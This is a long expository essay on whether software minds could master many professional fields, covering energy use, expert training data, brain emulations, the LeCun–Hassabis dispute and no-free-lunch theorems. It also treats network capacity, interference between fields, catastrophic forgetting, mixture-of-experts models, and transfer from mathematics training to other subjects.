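Copying and merging do not reduce the energy needed to run the hardware. Suppose that a training run uses 100,000 chips for three months and that each draws a kilowatt, including cooling. The run draws 100 megawatts, as much as five million human brains at 20 watts each. Its total energy, about 216 gigawatt-hours, would run 20,000 brains for sixty years. That is close to the number of people it would take to read the Qwen3 corpus, so software may have no great advantage in energy per page, although a run on fewer chips would compare better. However, a company can buy 100 megawatts for one software mind, whereas extra energy would not enable one human brain to do the work of thousands.

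Hinton argues that digital computers use a lot of energy because what they learn has to be copyable. The same weights must give the same results on any chip, which takes precise manufacturing and high power. A computer that exploited the quirks of its own components could use much less power, but its knowledge would work only on that machine and would be lost when the machine failed, as a person's knowledge is lost at death. It could pass on what it knew only by teaching, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Such a machine would share several of the limits that make people specialise.

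Many fields also lack enough good material to learn from. General text teaches a model about law, but to produce the documents law firms use, it needs examples from practising lawyers. *The sample efficiency black hole* reports that data companies recruit legal experts to write realistic merger reviews, consultants to write market research, and word-processing specialists to turn old documents into polished files. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. In reinforcement learning, the model may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice.

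So each additional field still has a cost, which the developer now bears by paying experts. If a skill took 300 experts a hundred hours each at $100 an hour, it would cost $3 million. A thousand skills would cost $3 billion, which a large company could afford. Money helps less when a speciality has only forty practitioners in the world, or when the best of them refuse to explain what they do. However, the essay does not show that models need this much expert data. Developers may buy more than they need because it is cheap compared with their revenue.

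Experiments take time that faster thinking cannot save. Sotala discusses Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate the benefit of extra processors. If a fraction *f* of a job can go *n* times faster and the rest cannot, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

A year-long biology project might involve ten months of analysis and two months of waiting for cells to grow. A mind that thought a thousand times faster would finish the analysis in about seven hours but still wait two months for the cells, so the project would go only six times faster.

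This delay limits how quickly a mind can master a field more than how many fields it can master. While the cells grow, the same system could test concrete for a bridge and follow a case through the courts, because its copies can attend to all three. A person could also start all three, but would have to divide her working hours among them. Sotala similarly points out that extra processors may not solve a problem sooner but can handle a larger one in the same time. The remaining constraint is the number of laboratories, which copying a program does not increase.

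Physical skill is another area where people learn more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to *The sample efficiency black hole*. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of earlier bodily experience, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data. People can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. Text is little help, because much of what a surgeon or a carpenter knows has never been written down. A thousand robots with the same body could pool their practice by averaging what each one learned, as copies of a language model do. They would still have to learn from mistakes with real objects, such as dropping them, and some of what they learned might not suit a robot with different hands.

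Slow feedback is harder to escape. A physician who wants to know whether a treatment prevents heart attacks over ten years has to wait ten years, and so does a program. Copies of the program in a thousand hospitals could pool their results and eventually learn from more patients than any physician sees in a career. The program could also study records of past patients without waiting, but a record shows only what happened under the chosen treatment, not what would have happened under another. If sicker patients received the stronger drug, it may look harmful even though it helped. In fields like this, a software mind could match established professionals by learning what they know, but it could not quickly move far beyond them.

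### Emulated brains

Like other software, a whole-brain emulation could be saved, copied and run on a fast computer, but it would learn as the original person did. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so everything in this section about emulations is speculative.

The economist Robin Hanson described the consequences in Extropy (1994), a magazine about future technology. In his example, copies of a contract lawyer could start work immediately because they would already be trained, and most of the world's contract lawyers might soon be copies of one person. In trades where no emulated person had training, investors could lend copies the money to learn. Hanson expected emulations to master book learning quickly but to learn most jobs more slowly, by watching and working with colleagues, most of whom would at first be ordinary people working at ordinary speed.

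Hanson described the same logic more recently in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Somebody could train one emulation as a good lawyer and then make a billion copies of it. Competition would push wages down towards the cost of the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever extra pay it took to get two productive emulations to compete. With a billion copies, that share would be almost nothing whether the training covered one field or four, so cheap copying does not in itself explain why Hanson pictures specialists. He expects the best-suited person to be chosen for each job because competition would reward even small differences in skill.

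An emulation could study for longer than any person. Hanson expects emulated minds to become fragile after perhaps several centuries of experience, and the 1994 article suggests they might gradually lose the ability to learn. If learning and upkeep took as many hours as they do for an ordinary person, 300 subjective years would allow about 14 fields, compared with six or seven in sixty years. At a thousand times human speed, those 300 years would pass in 110 days. A longer life would add almost no further fields, because an emulated brain would forget as a human one does.

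Copying would not let an emulation learn without tiring either. Sotala describes a proposal to save an emulation while it is rested, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved version. Hanson similarly expects many workers to be copies that work for eight hours and then end, which would cut hardware costs per working hour by two-thirds. Fresh copies could draft contracts this way indefinitely, but they could not build up knowledge, because deleting a tired copy also deletes what it learned that day. Removing the fatigue but keeping the learning would require a much better understanding of the brain than making the emulation did.

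The faster route to many fields would be to copy one person several times and have each copy study a different one, such as medicine, engineering or law. Bostrom doubted that anyone could easily combine what the copies had learned, and said the first emulations would be unable to swap memories because they would have no standard format for them. The research on merging suggests that copies of the same person would be better candidates than emulations of two different people, since they would start with identical connections. Nobody knows whether averaging the changes in two emulated brains would produce a person with both skills or a confused one. Until someone found a way to combine their skills, the copies would have to explain things to each other in words, though on fast enough computers a week's discussion might take ten minutes.

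## Must a finite network trade breadth for depth?

A software mind can read far more than any person, but everything it learns has to fit into a finite number of weights. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that finite resources favour specialisation in machines as well as in people. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun is one of the four authors. If they are right, premise 3 of the argument, that only the human limits force a mind to be narrow, is in doubt.

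### The case from finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spends a fixed amount of energy on a limited set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share in the second system shrinks towards zero. They see a similar pattern in biology, where an organism that can live in several environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them. They also cite negative transfer, where learning one task worsens performance on another, because tasks can compete for a network's capacity or require opposite changes to its weights. They therefore expect a system that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry to be worse at proteins than a specialist such as AlphaFold.

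The point about energy is correct, but the number of human disciplines is finite. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training cuts a model's error rate in a field by a fifth. If a developer divides a training budget equally among 100 unrelated fields, the resulting broad model makes about 1.56 times as many errors in law as a specialist trained with the whole budget. If the specialist gets 2% of legal questions wrong, the broad model gets about 3% wrong. If established lawyers get 5% wrong, both models have mastered law.

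A trade-off between breadth and depth can therefore exist without preventing mastery. Goldfeder and colleagues consider the best performance possible on a given budget, while the argument about software minds requires only professional performance, and a developer can enlarge the budget. Their point matters more where second best is worth little, as in a race to design a drug.

They also weaken their case against breadth by allowing that a broad system might match the specialists if it sent each problem to a dedicated part of itself. For high-stakes work they recommend building strong specialists and, where necessary, combining them into larger systems. Either design could count as one mind with many skills. They propose that the field aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and they would measure it by how quickly it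 learns. Such a system would be extremely broad if it kept its old skills while learning new ones.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The disagreement became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. His example was chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves.

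Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis meant by a general intelligence a system that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared both brains and AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning.

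Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A simple count supports this. Suppose a problem requires a yes-or-no answer based on 300 yes-or-no facts. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of facts, and a completely arbitrary rule would need a separate stored answer for each. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no brain or network could learn most such rules.

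Medical diagnosis does not follow an arbitrary rule, however. A physician with 300 findings about a patient can ignore most of them, and a small change in one finding usually leaves the diagnosis the same. As LeCun uses the word "specialised", a system that mastered every human discipline would still be specialised, because all the disciplines together are a tiny fraction of what is possible. Hassabis could accept that and still call the system general. Their dispute is largely about what "general" should mean, and neither has claimed that a network cannot learn both law and medicine.

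### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

Hassabis and LeCun's group both refer to the "no free lunch" theorem, which people often summarise as "no algorithm is best at everything". The best-known version, from Wolpert and Macready (1997), concerns search, such as looking for the strongest alloy among many candidates. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) gives an exact statement.

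Let *X* be a finite set of candidates and let a problem *f* give each candidate one of a finite number of scores. A search algorithm tests candidates one at a time, never repeats one, and learns nothing except their scores. Write *S*(*f*, *m*, *a*) for the first *m* scores that algorithm *a* obtains on problem *f*, and let *c* be any way of turning those scores into a measure of performance, such as the highest score so far. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any *m* and any level of performance *k*,

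Σ δ(*k*, *c*(*S*(*f*, *m*, *a*))) = Σ δ(*k*, *c*(*S*(*f*, *m*, *b*))),

where δ is 1 if its two entries are equal and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over every possible problem *f*. Each sum counts the problems on which an algorithm achieves performance *k*. The counts are always equal, so the two algorithms have the same average performance over all problems.

For example, suppose there are three drawers, each of which may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two drawers will find at least one coin in six of the eight, whichever drawers they choose, even if they look in the first before choosing the second. But if the owner always keeps a coin in the left-hand drawer, opening that one first works every time. Wolpert and Macready concluded that a search must exploit knowledge about the problem to do better than chance.

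Similar theorems apply to learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Wolpert proved in 1996. Any learner's accuracy on unseen examples averages 50% over all possible two-class classification problems. A second theorem is that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly.

All possible problems are a strange collection to average over, because most have no pattern and the cases a learner has seen don't help it predict the next one. In a later version of the theorem, which covers smaller collections, Igel and Toussaint prove that all search algorithms perform equally well if and only if every problem is as likely as each version of it made by shuffling its scores among the candidates.

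Human disciplines do not meet this condition. In pharmacology, for example, similar doses of a drug usually have similar effects. If somebody shuffled the effects of all possible doses, 50 milligrams might cure a patient, 51 might kill her and 52 might do nothing. Igel and Toussaint show that a constraint of this kind is enough to stop the theorem from applying. If the best and worst possible results never lie next to each other, some shuffled versions of each problem are missing from the collection, and one algorithm can then outperform another across the whole collection.

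Real data also have patterns that a general learner can use. Goldblum and colleagues measure this by compression, since a computer can describe patterned data more briefly than it can list them. Random data almost never compress. At most one string of bits in 512 has a description ten bits shorter than itself. But the labels in most of the real datasets they tested compressed well. They also rearranged tables of data about online advertising and airline delays as images and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks learned useful patterns, although the tables looked nothing like photographs.

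These experiments are good evidence that one kind of learner can work in many fields. They do not show that a single trained network can retain what it needs for all of them at once, because a developer could use the same method to train a separate network for each field. The theorem does not settle that question either, because it compares ways of learning and does not measure how much a trained network can remember. Even when its condition fails, the theorem guarantees only that some algorithms are better than others on a given collection of problems, not that any one algorithm is best at every problem in the collection.

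### How much a network can hold

A network might still run out of room. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit into a language model by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, all chosen at random so that a model could not guess them from anything else it had learned.

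The random choices make it possible to count the information exactly. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, for instance, so learning one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The other details bring the total to about 47 bits a person. The place of work adds no bits because the employer determines it. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored, then divided by the number of weights. The result was about 2 bits per weight for many sizes and shapes of network.

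Models reached this figure only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, usually in different words. With 100 appearances, it fell to 1 bit per weight. The models could answer questions about the facts, not just recite the biography. Storing each weight as an 8-bit number did not change capacity, but 4-bit numbers reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, from models trained on random strings of tokens. A language model can compress text because the tokens it predicts well take fewer bits to record. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can compress them only if it has memorised them. The researchers increased the amount of training data until the total saving stopped growing, and took that maximum saving as the model's capacity. The models in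 their table of results are very small, with 80,000 to 6.9 million weights. Storing the weights more precisely raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a related test in which networks memorised random labels and stored only about 0.8 bits per weight. The constant evidently depends on what a network has to memorise and how it trains.

At one bit per character, English carries roughly six bits per word. A book of 100,000 words contains about 600,000 bits, and a professional library of 1,000 such books contains 600 million. At 2 bits per weight, a network with a trillion weights holds 2 trillion bits.

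| What the network memorised | Bits per weight | Libraries of 1,000 books in a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 6,000 |
| Invented biographies, 1,000 encounters | 2 | 3,300 |
| Invented biographies, 100 encounters | 1 | 1,700 |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 1,300 |

These figures extrapolate a long way, since a trillion weights is over 100,000 times more than the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table. A network also needs some of its weights for grammar and reasoning. But 1,300 professions do not each require a separate library of 1,000 books, and real libraries contain repeated material, both within each library and between them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion weights could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They assume that those 20.5 billion words contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is a guess.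 At six bits per word, the requirement would rise to about 60 billion weights, still far below a trillion.

### Why stored facts are not skill

A network that had stored a thousand law books might still draft a poor contract. Skill means handling cases that are not in the books, and the storage a skill needs has little to do with how many cases it covers. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers would fill about 16 million bits, but a short program for long multiplication produces every entry and works for longer numbers too.

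Li (2026) concludes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that better training can fit a skill into fewer weights, but not an arbitrary fact. He tested 93 models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions whose answers cannot be worked out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure university was founded. The logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. By contrast, he cites findings that a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests of reasoning and general ability.

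This is a preprint by one researcher at a company, and part of the progress on standard tests may come from test answers appearing in the models' training data. Even so, the contrast is large enough that the library calculation is a poor guide to skill. Some skills may need far less room than the books that teach them, and others may depend on long calculations or practice, which extra storage does not supply.

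Li's results also suggest that no network will soon know everything. Because scores rise with the logarithm of size, a developer has to multiply the number of weights for each further gain in knowledge of obscure facts. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name the speciality and one work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Professionals don't memorise such details either. A lawyer looks up the case she needs, and a model with a search tool can do the same.

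Limited capacity may even help a network develop skill. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace these with general patterns that applied to many passages. A network with room to memorise every contract would have less pressure to learn what contracts have in common.

### When fields interfere

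Enough room does not guarantee that fields leave each other alone, because training on any text can change weights that other skills depend on. Let *g*ₘ be the slope of the prediction penalty on medical text, with one number for each weight, and let *g*ₗ be the slope on legal text. A small training step of size η on medicine changes the penalty on law by about

−η (*g*ₘ · *g*ₗ),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, studying medicine also improves law. If it is negative, studying medicine makes law worse, and engineers say that the gradients conflict.

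Training on both fields together follows the average of the two slopes, which softens the conflict. If the slopes are equally large and point 120 degrees apart, both fields still improve, but only half as fast as they would if the slopes were unrelated. A field can still get worse when another dominates the training. If the legal slope is three times as large as the medical one, at the same angle, law improves and medicine gets worse.

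Conflicts do not always mean that skill is being lost.

Once joint training has settled, the average of the two slopes is zero, so either both are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. If both are zero, a small change to the weights would not improve performance in either field. If they are opposed, a small change that improved performance in one field would worsen it in the other, though perhaps only slightly.

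Larger networks should suffer less from interference between subjects. Two random directions in the space of *N* weights typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is a tenth for 100 weights and a millionth for a trillion. Training on real subjects does not change the weights in random directions, since medicine and law share a language and many of the same weights, so this calculation shows only why size could help.

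Translation and other multilingual work provided an early test. In 2019 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained models of a fixed size on more and more languages. Adding languages at first helped those with little text of their own, but beyond a certain number average performance fell, an effect they called the "curse of multilinguality". The decline was smaller in larger models. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues estimated that a developer who doubles the number of languages can avoid a loss in performance by making the model about 1.2 times as large and using about 1.7 times as much text in total. If that pattern continued, 32 times as many languages would need a model only about 2.3 times as large. Disciplines may share more or less than languages do, so this figure can't be applied to them directly.

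Allen-Zhu and Li measured a more severe kind of interference by mixing their biography data with useless text, at seven useless tokens for every useful one. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the mixture reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. At that reduced capacity, a trillion weights would hold about 83 of the libraries described above. The reduction fell to a factor of three when each fact appeared 300 times, and to 1.3 when it appeared 1,000 times.

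Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web page carries the name of its site, cut the loss at 100 encounters from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. The models learned to prioritise the marked passages without being told to. Much of the original loss therefore came from poor use of the models' capacity rather than a lack of it. A second discipline is not useless text, but the experiment suggests that a field with few documents is the most likely to suffer in a broad model, and that more repetition or clearer labels would help.

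### Learning fields in sequence

Interference is worst when a network learns one field after another. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two. As it learned the second set, it rapidly lost the ability to do the first. They called this catastrophic interference, and most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

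A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose its answer to a medical question is *w*₁ + *w*₂ and its answer to a legal question is *w*₁. The right answer to both is 1, and both weights start at 0.

1. Training on medicine raises both weights equally, to 0.5, and the medical answer is now correct.
2. Training on law alone then raises *w*₁ to 1, and the legal answer is correct.
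3. The medical answer has become 1.5, although nobody trained the network to change it.

The network had enough capacity for both fields, since *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0 answers both questions correctly. It missed that solution because nothing in the legal training penalised errors in medicine. If it trains on medicine and then law again, the medical answer ends at 1.25, and each further round halves the error. Pretraining mixes fields from the start, so every stretch of training penalises errors in each of them. A model can therefore learn law and medicine from the same corpus without losing either.

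A developer adding a field to a trained model can mix old training text with the new to preserve the model's existing skills, a method called replay. If the new field had 10 billion tokens and an equal amount of old text were enough, the old text would be only about 0.03% of a corpus the size of Qwen3's. Nobody can be sure in advance that this will be enough, because the sample may contain no examples of a rare skill.

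Another method protects the weights that matter most to old skills. In elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017 with Hassabis among the authors, the network learns the new task while paying an extra penalty of

(λ/2) Σ *Fᵢ*(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ**)²,

where θ*ᵢ** is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Important weights become stiff and unimportant ones stay free to move. With each added task more weights become stiff, so the network gradually finds it harder to learn. Developers can also freeze the old weights and give each new field its own component.

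Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing old skills, remained an open problem in 2026. In January Hassabis said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" before general AI, according to Fortune (2026). In May The Decoder reported that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, considered the ability to learn from experience still missing. Both opinions come from one company, but its researchers are well placed to know what their own models can do.

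The gap affects how software could master many fields more than whether it could. A model with fixed weights forgets nothing, so it doesn't need the hours of practice that limit how many fields a human polymath can keep up. But it also learns nothing lasting from its work until developers train a new version, whereas a good lawyer improves with every case. Training that version on the old fields as well as the new material costs far more than teaching one lawyer a new statute, although every copy of the model then benefits.

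### Sending each token to a few experts

If fields interfere when they share weights, a network could keep some of its weights separate. Mixture-of-experts models do this in most or all of their layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 128 sub-networks in each such layer and uses eight of them for each token.

1. It receives a list of numbers, *x*, that represents the token and relevant parts of the text before it.
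2. A router uses *x* to calculate a score for each of the 128 experts.
3. The program keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
4. It converts the eight scores into shares, *pᵢ*, that add up to 1.
5. Each chosen expert *Eᵢ* processes *x*, and the layer adds up their results in proportion to their shares:

*y* = Σ *pᵢEᵢ*(*x*).

The next layer then chooses again from its own experts. Developers do not assign subjects to the experts. The router starts with random weights and learns along with the rest of the network. Training usually pushes it to spread the work evenly, because otherwise it may send nearly everything to a few experts.

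The experts in a mixture-of-experts network often divide the work differently from human specialists. In 2024, the French company Mistral AI found that the choice of experts in its Mixtral model was almost the same for physics and computing papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for mathematics exercises. The choice seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code. The Allen Institute for AI found clearer specialisation by subject in its OLMoE model, which had 64 smaller experts in each layer, compared with Mixtral's eight. Some experts therefore favour certain subjects, but they match human disciplines only loosely, and every token also passes through parts of the network that all subjects share.

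Goldfeder and colleagues describe routing as an acknowledgement that uniform networks have limits. It is at least as much a way to save computation, because a developer can add experts without increasing the computation per token. If routing succeeds by specialising internally, as Goldfeder and colleagues claim and Sotala's case for purpose-built parts would also suggest, the specialised parts do not have to correspond to professions. A part that handles lists or units of measurement could serve a chemist and an accountant equally well.

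A network loses little storage capacity when it is divided into separate experts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts per layer stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary network of the same total size, although it used just 8.8% of its weights for each token. Li found that the total number of weights in a mixture-of-experts model predicts its factual knowledge better than the number it uses at once.

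### What breadth costs per answer

Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each weight in use. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token, so it performs about 44 billion operations. Alibaba also offers a version with 4 billion weights, trained partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate larger ones. It uses all its weights for every token and performs about 8 billion operations, 5.5 times fewer.

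The difference in memory is much greater. At two bytes per weight, the large model fills 470 gigabytes and the small one fills eight. A hospital that wanted to run a model on an ordinary computer could use only the small one. But a company that trained a separate 4-billion-weight specialist for each of fifty fields would have to store 400 gigabytes, almost as much as the large model.

Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would then cost about $61 from the large model and $11 from the small one. If a wrong answer costs $50 to correct, the large model is the better choice if it prevents more than one additional error per million answers. Real systems use their chips less efficiently and may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Even if that made the cost difference a hundred times larger,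 the large model would need to prevent only one additional error per 10,000 answers.

This comparison measures the cost of size more than the cost of breadth, because the small Qwen3 model also covers many fields. A specialist model of the same size might match the large model on routine work in its own field, such as sorting insurance claims, and would then be the sensible choice for a company that handles millions of them. Where mistakes are expensive and a question may require knowledge of a second discipline, saving a few thousandths of a cent per answer is a weak reason to give up breadth.

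## Does training in one field make a language model better in others?

If training in one field also improved a language model in others, a developer could produce a model that masters law, medicine and engineering with less training. Researchers usually test for this by training an existing model further on mathematics alone and comparing its scores in other subjects before and after. Mathematics is convenient because a computer can check the answers. Many of these experiments start from a base model, which has been pretrained but has had little practice at answering questions in a required form.

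### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 publicly available models that their developers had trained to reason. They sorted the tests into mathematics, other reasoning (such as science, programming and medicine) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. To compare models they defined a Transferability Index. Suppose a group contains *n* tests, and a model scores *bᵢ* on test *i* before the extra training and *mᵢ* afterwards. The average relative gain for the group is

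*G* = (1/*n*) Σ (*mᵢ* − *bᵢ*)/*bᵢ*,

and the index for that group is

TI = 100 × *G*(group) / *G*(mathematics).

An index of 50 means that the group's scores rose half as much, in relative terms, as the mathematics scores. A negative index means that the group's scores fell while the mathematics scores rose.

Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which often became worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But the models also differed in size, data and design, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights. They trained two versions on the same mathematics problems. One imitated correct worked solutions by a larger Qwen model, and the other made its own attempts and was rewarded for correct answers.

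| Test | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
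| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both versions became much better at mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning did so without getting worse elsewhere. Scores in medicine, the subject in the table closest to a profession, rose by less than three points.

The scores are more informative than the index, because relative gains give too much weight to tests on which the model started badly. The planning score rose by 511%, which outweighs the changes on the other reasoning tests. Huan and colleagues report an index for other reasoning of 79.6 after reinforcement learning and 68.6 after imitation, although their published scores give about 84 and 86. Without the planning test, the figures would be about 15 and zero. The index also becomes very large when mathematics scores barely improve. A third version of the model, which imitated solutions written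 without extended reasoning, gained only modestly in mathematics but had an index of 741.5.

Imitation probably does more damage because the model has to reproduce another model's text word for word, including habits that have nothing to do with mathematics. Huan and colleagues asked both versions to write a resignation email. The choice of words differed from the base model's at 14 tokens after reinforcement learning and at 158 after imitation. Many of the 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are useful in a proof but don't belong in such an email.

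Some of the apparent losses may come from the format of the answers rather than from lost knowledge. A model that guessed yes or no on HaluEval would be right about half the time, so a score of 2.3% suggests that the model had stopped answering in a form the marking program could read.

### Which fields gain

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used the same reinforcement learning method to train Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems from one field at a time. The six fields were mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, which mainly means predicting what a program will output without running it.

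The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another field. They improved much less at logic, tables and simulation unless they trained on them directly. Training in other fields helped much more with easier mathematics problems than with AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, which almost any further training could bring out.

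*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights. The study used 5,000 problems from each of four fields. The logic problems concern islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles cover 36 other types of task. The table shows how many percentage points each score rose during training.

| Training field | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
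|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |
| *Approximate starting score (%)* | *40* | *10* | *21* | *2* |

Training on logic problems raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, but training on mathematics raised the logic score only a little. Only training on logic took the logic score close to 100%.

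The science column is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The science test, GPQA, offers four possible answers to each question, so random guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, which is still worse than guessing. It may have learned no science and only become better at finishing with an answer in the expected form. The mathematics column is stronger evidence because the model has to produce the answer itself, but the same improvement in form could account for part of those gains too.

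### When mathematics does harm

The choice of mathematics problems matters as well as the method. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary problems and on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training on Countdown alone raised the base model's score in the game from 1% to 77% but lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 70% to 24%. Training on ordinary problems alone raised the HumanEval score to 82% but lowered the score on a second programming test from 65% to 39%.

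When the model trained on both kinds together, its average programming score fell by only three points, so most of the damage seems to come from narrow practice material rather than mathematics itself.

The average score on puzzles rose from 9% to 22% after the combined mathematics training. Much of that gain came from zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, say, who lives in which house. The base model solved 0.27% of these before training and 18% afterwards. But training on programming alone raised the same score to 31%, and a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions scored 31.5% with neither kind of training. Mathematics training lowered that version's score to 25%. The base model could probably already solve many zebra puzzles but needed practice in presenting the answers.

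Problems about liars and truth-tellers give better evidence that mathematics training helps. The combined mathematics training raised the instruction-following version's score on these problems from 10% to 27%.

The way a question is presented can greatly affect a model's score. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-following version on the liar problems and then gave it a standard mathematics test. It scored 73% when the instructions around each question were worded as in training, and 2% when they used the usual wording for Qwen models. The same model took both tests, so the gap came from the wording rather than from a loss of mathematical ability.

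Training on harder problems in one field can make a model better in that field but worse in another. Cheng and colleagues compared training on all their mathematics problems with training mainly on the difficult ones. Training mainly on difficult problems led to a higscore on the mathematics test AIME24 (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower score on the coding test HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%).

How the solutions are written matters too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared several ways of teaching mathematics. Training Mistral-7B on short worked solutions mixed with ordinary conversation lowered six of eight scores in logic, science and common sense, compared with training on conversation alone. When the solutions used snippets of code, six scores also fell, five of them by less than 1.5 points.

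Training on long solutions had the opposite effect. LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on just 817 mathematics problems, beat the original on all six general tests. Its zebra-puzzle score rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. The solutions it imitated included checking earlier steps and trying other approaches, and LIMO began to do both in other subjects. Its average answer to a graduate-level science question grew from 443 tokens to nearly 4,000.

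Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the length of the solutions mattered. A related model, s1.1, had learned from 1,000 long solutions, most of them mathematical. The researchers had another language model shorten those solutions and trained a new version on the short ones. On a test of logical reasoning, the original model scored 65.4%, the version trained on long solutions 73.9% and the version trained on short solutions 59.6%. Both versions learned from the same problems, so the difference between them must come from how the solutions were written.

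Training in one field can improve a model in another without making its answers longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on the programming test HumanEval from 79.8% to 91.4%, while its average answer on that test shrank from 494 tokens to 201.

### Order and mixture

A developer can train a model on several fields one after another or all together. Yang and colleagues found that the order can matter a great deal. A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, the score expected from guessing.

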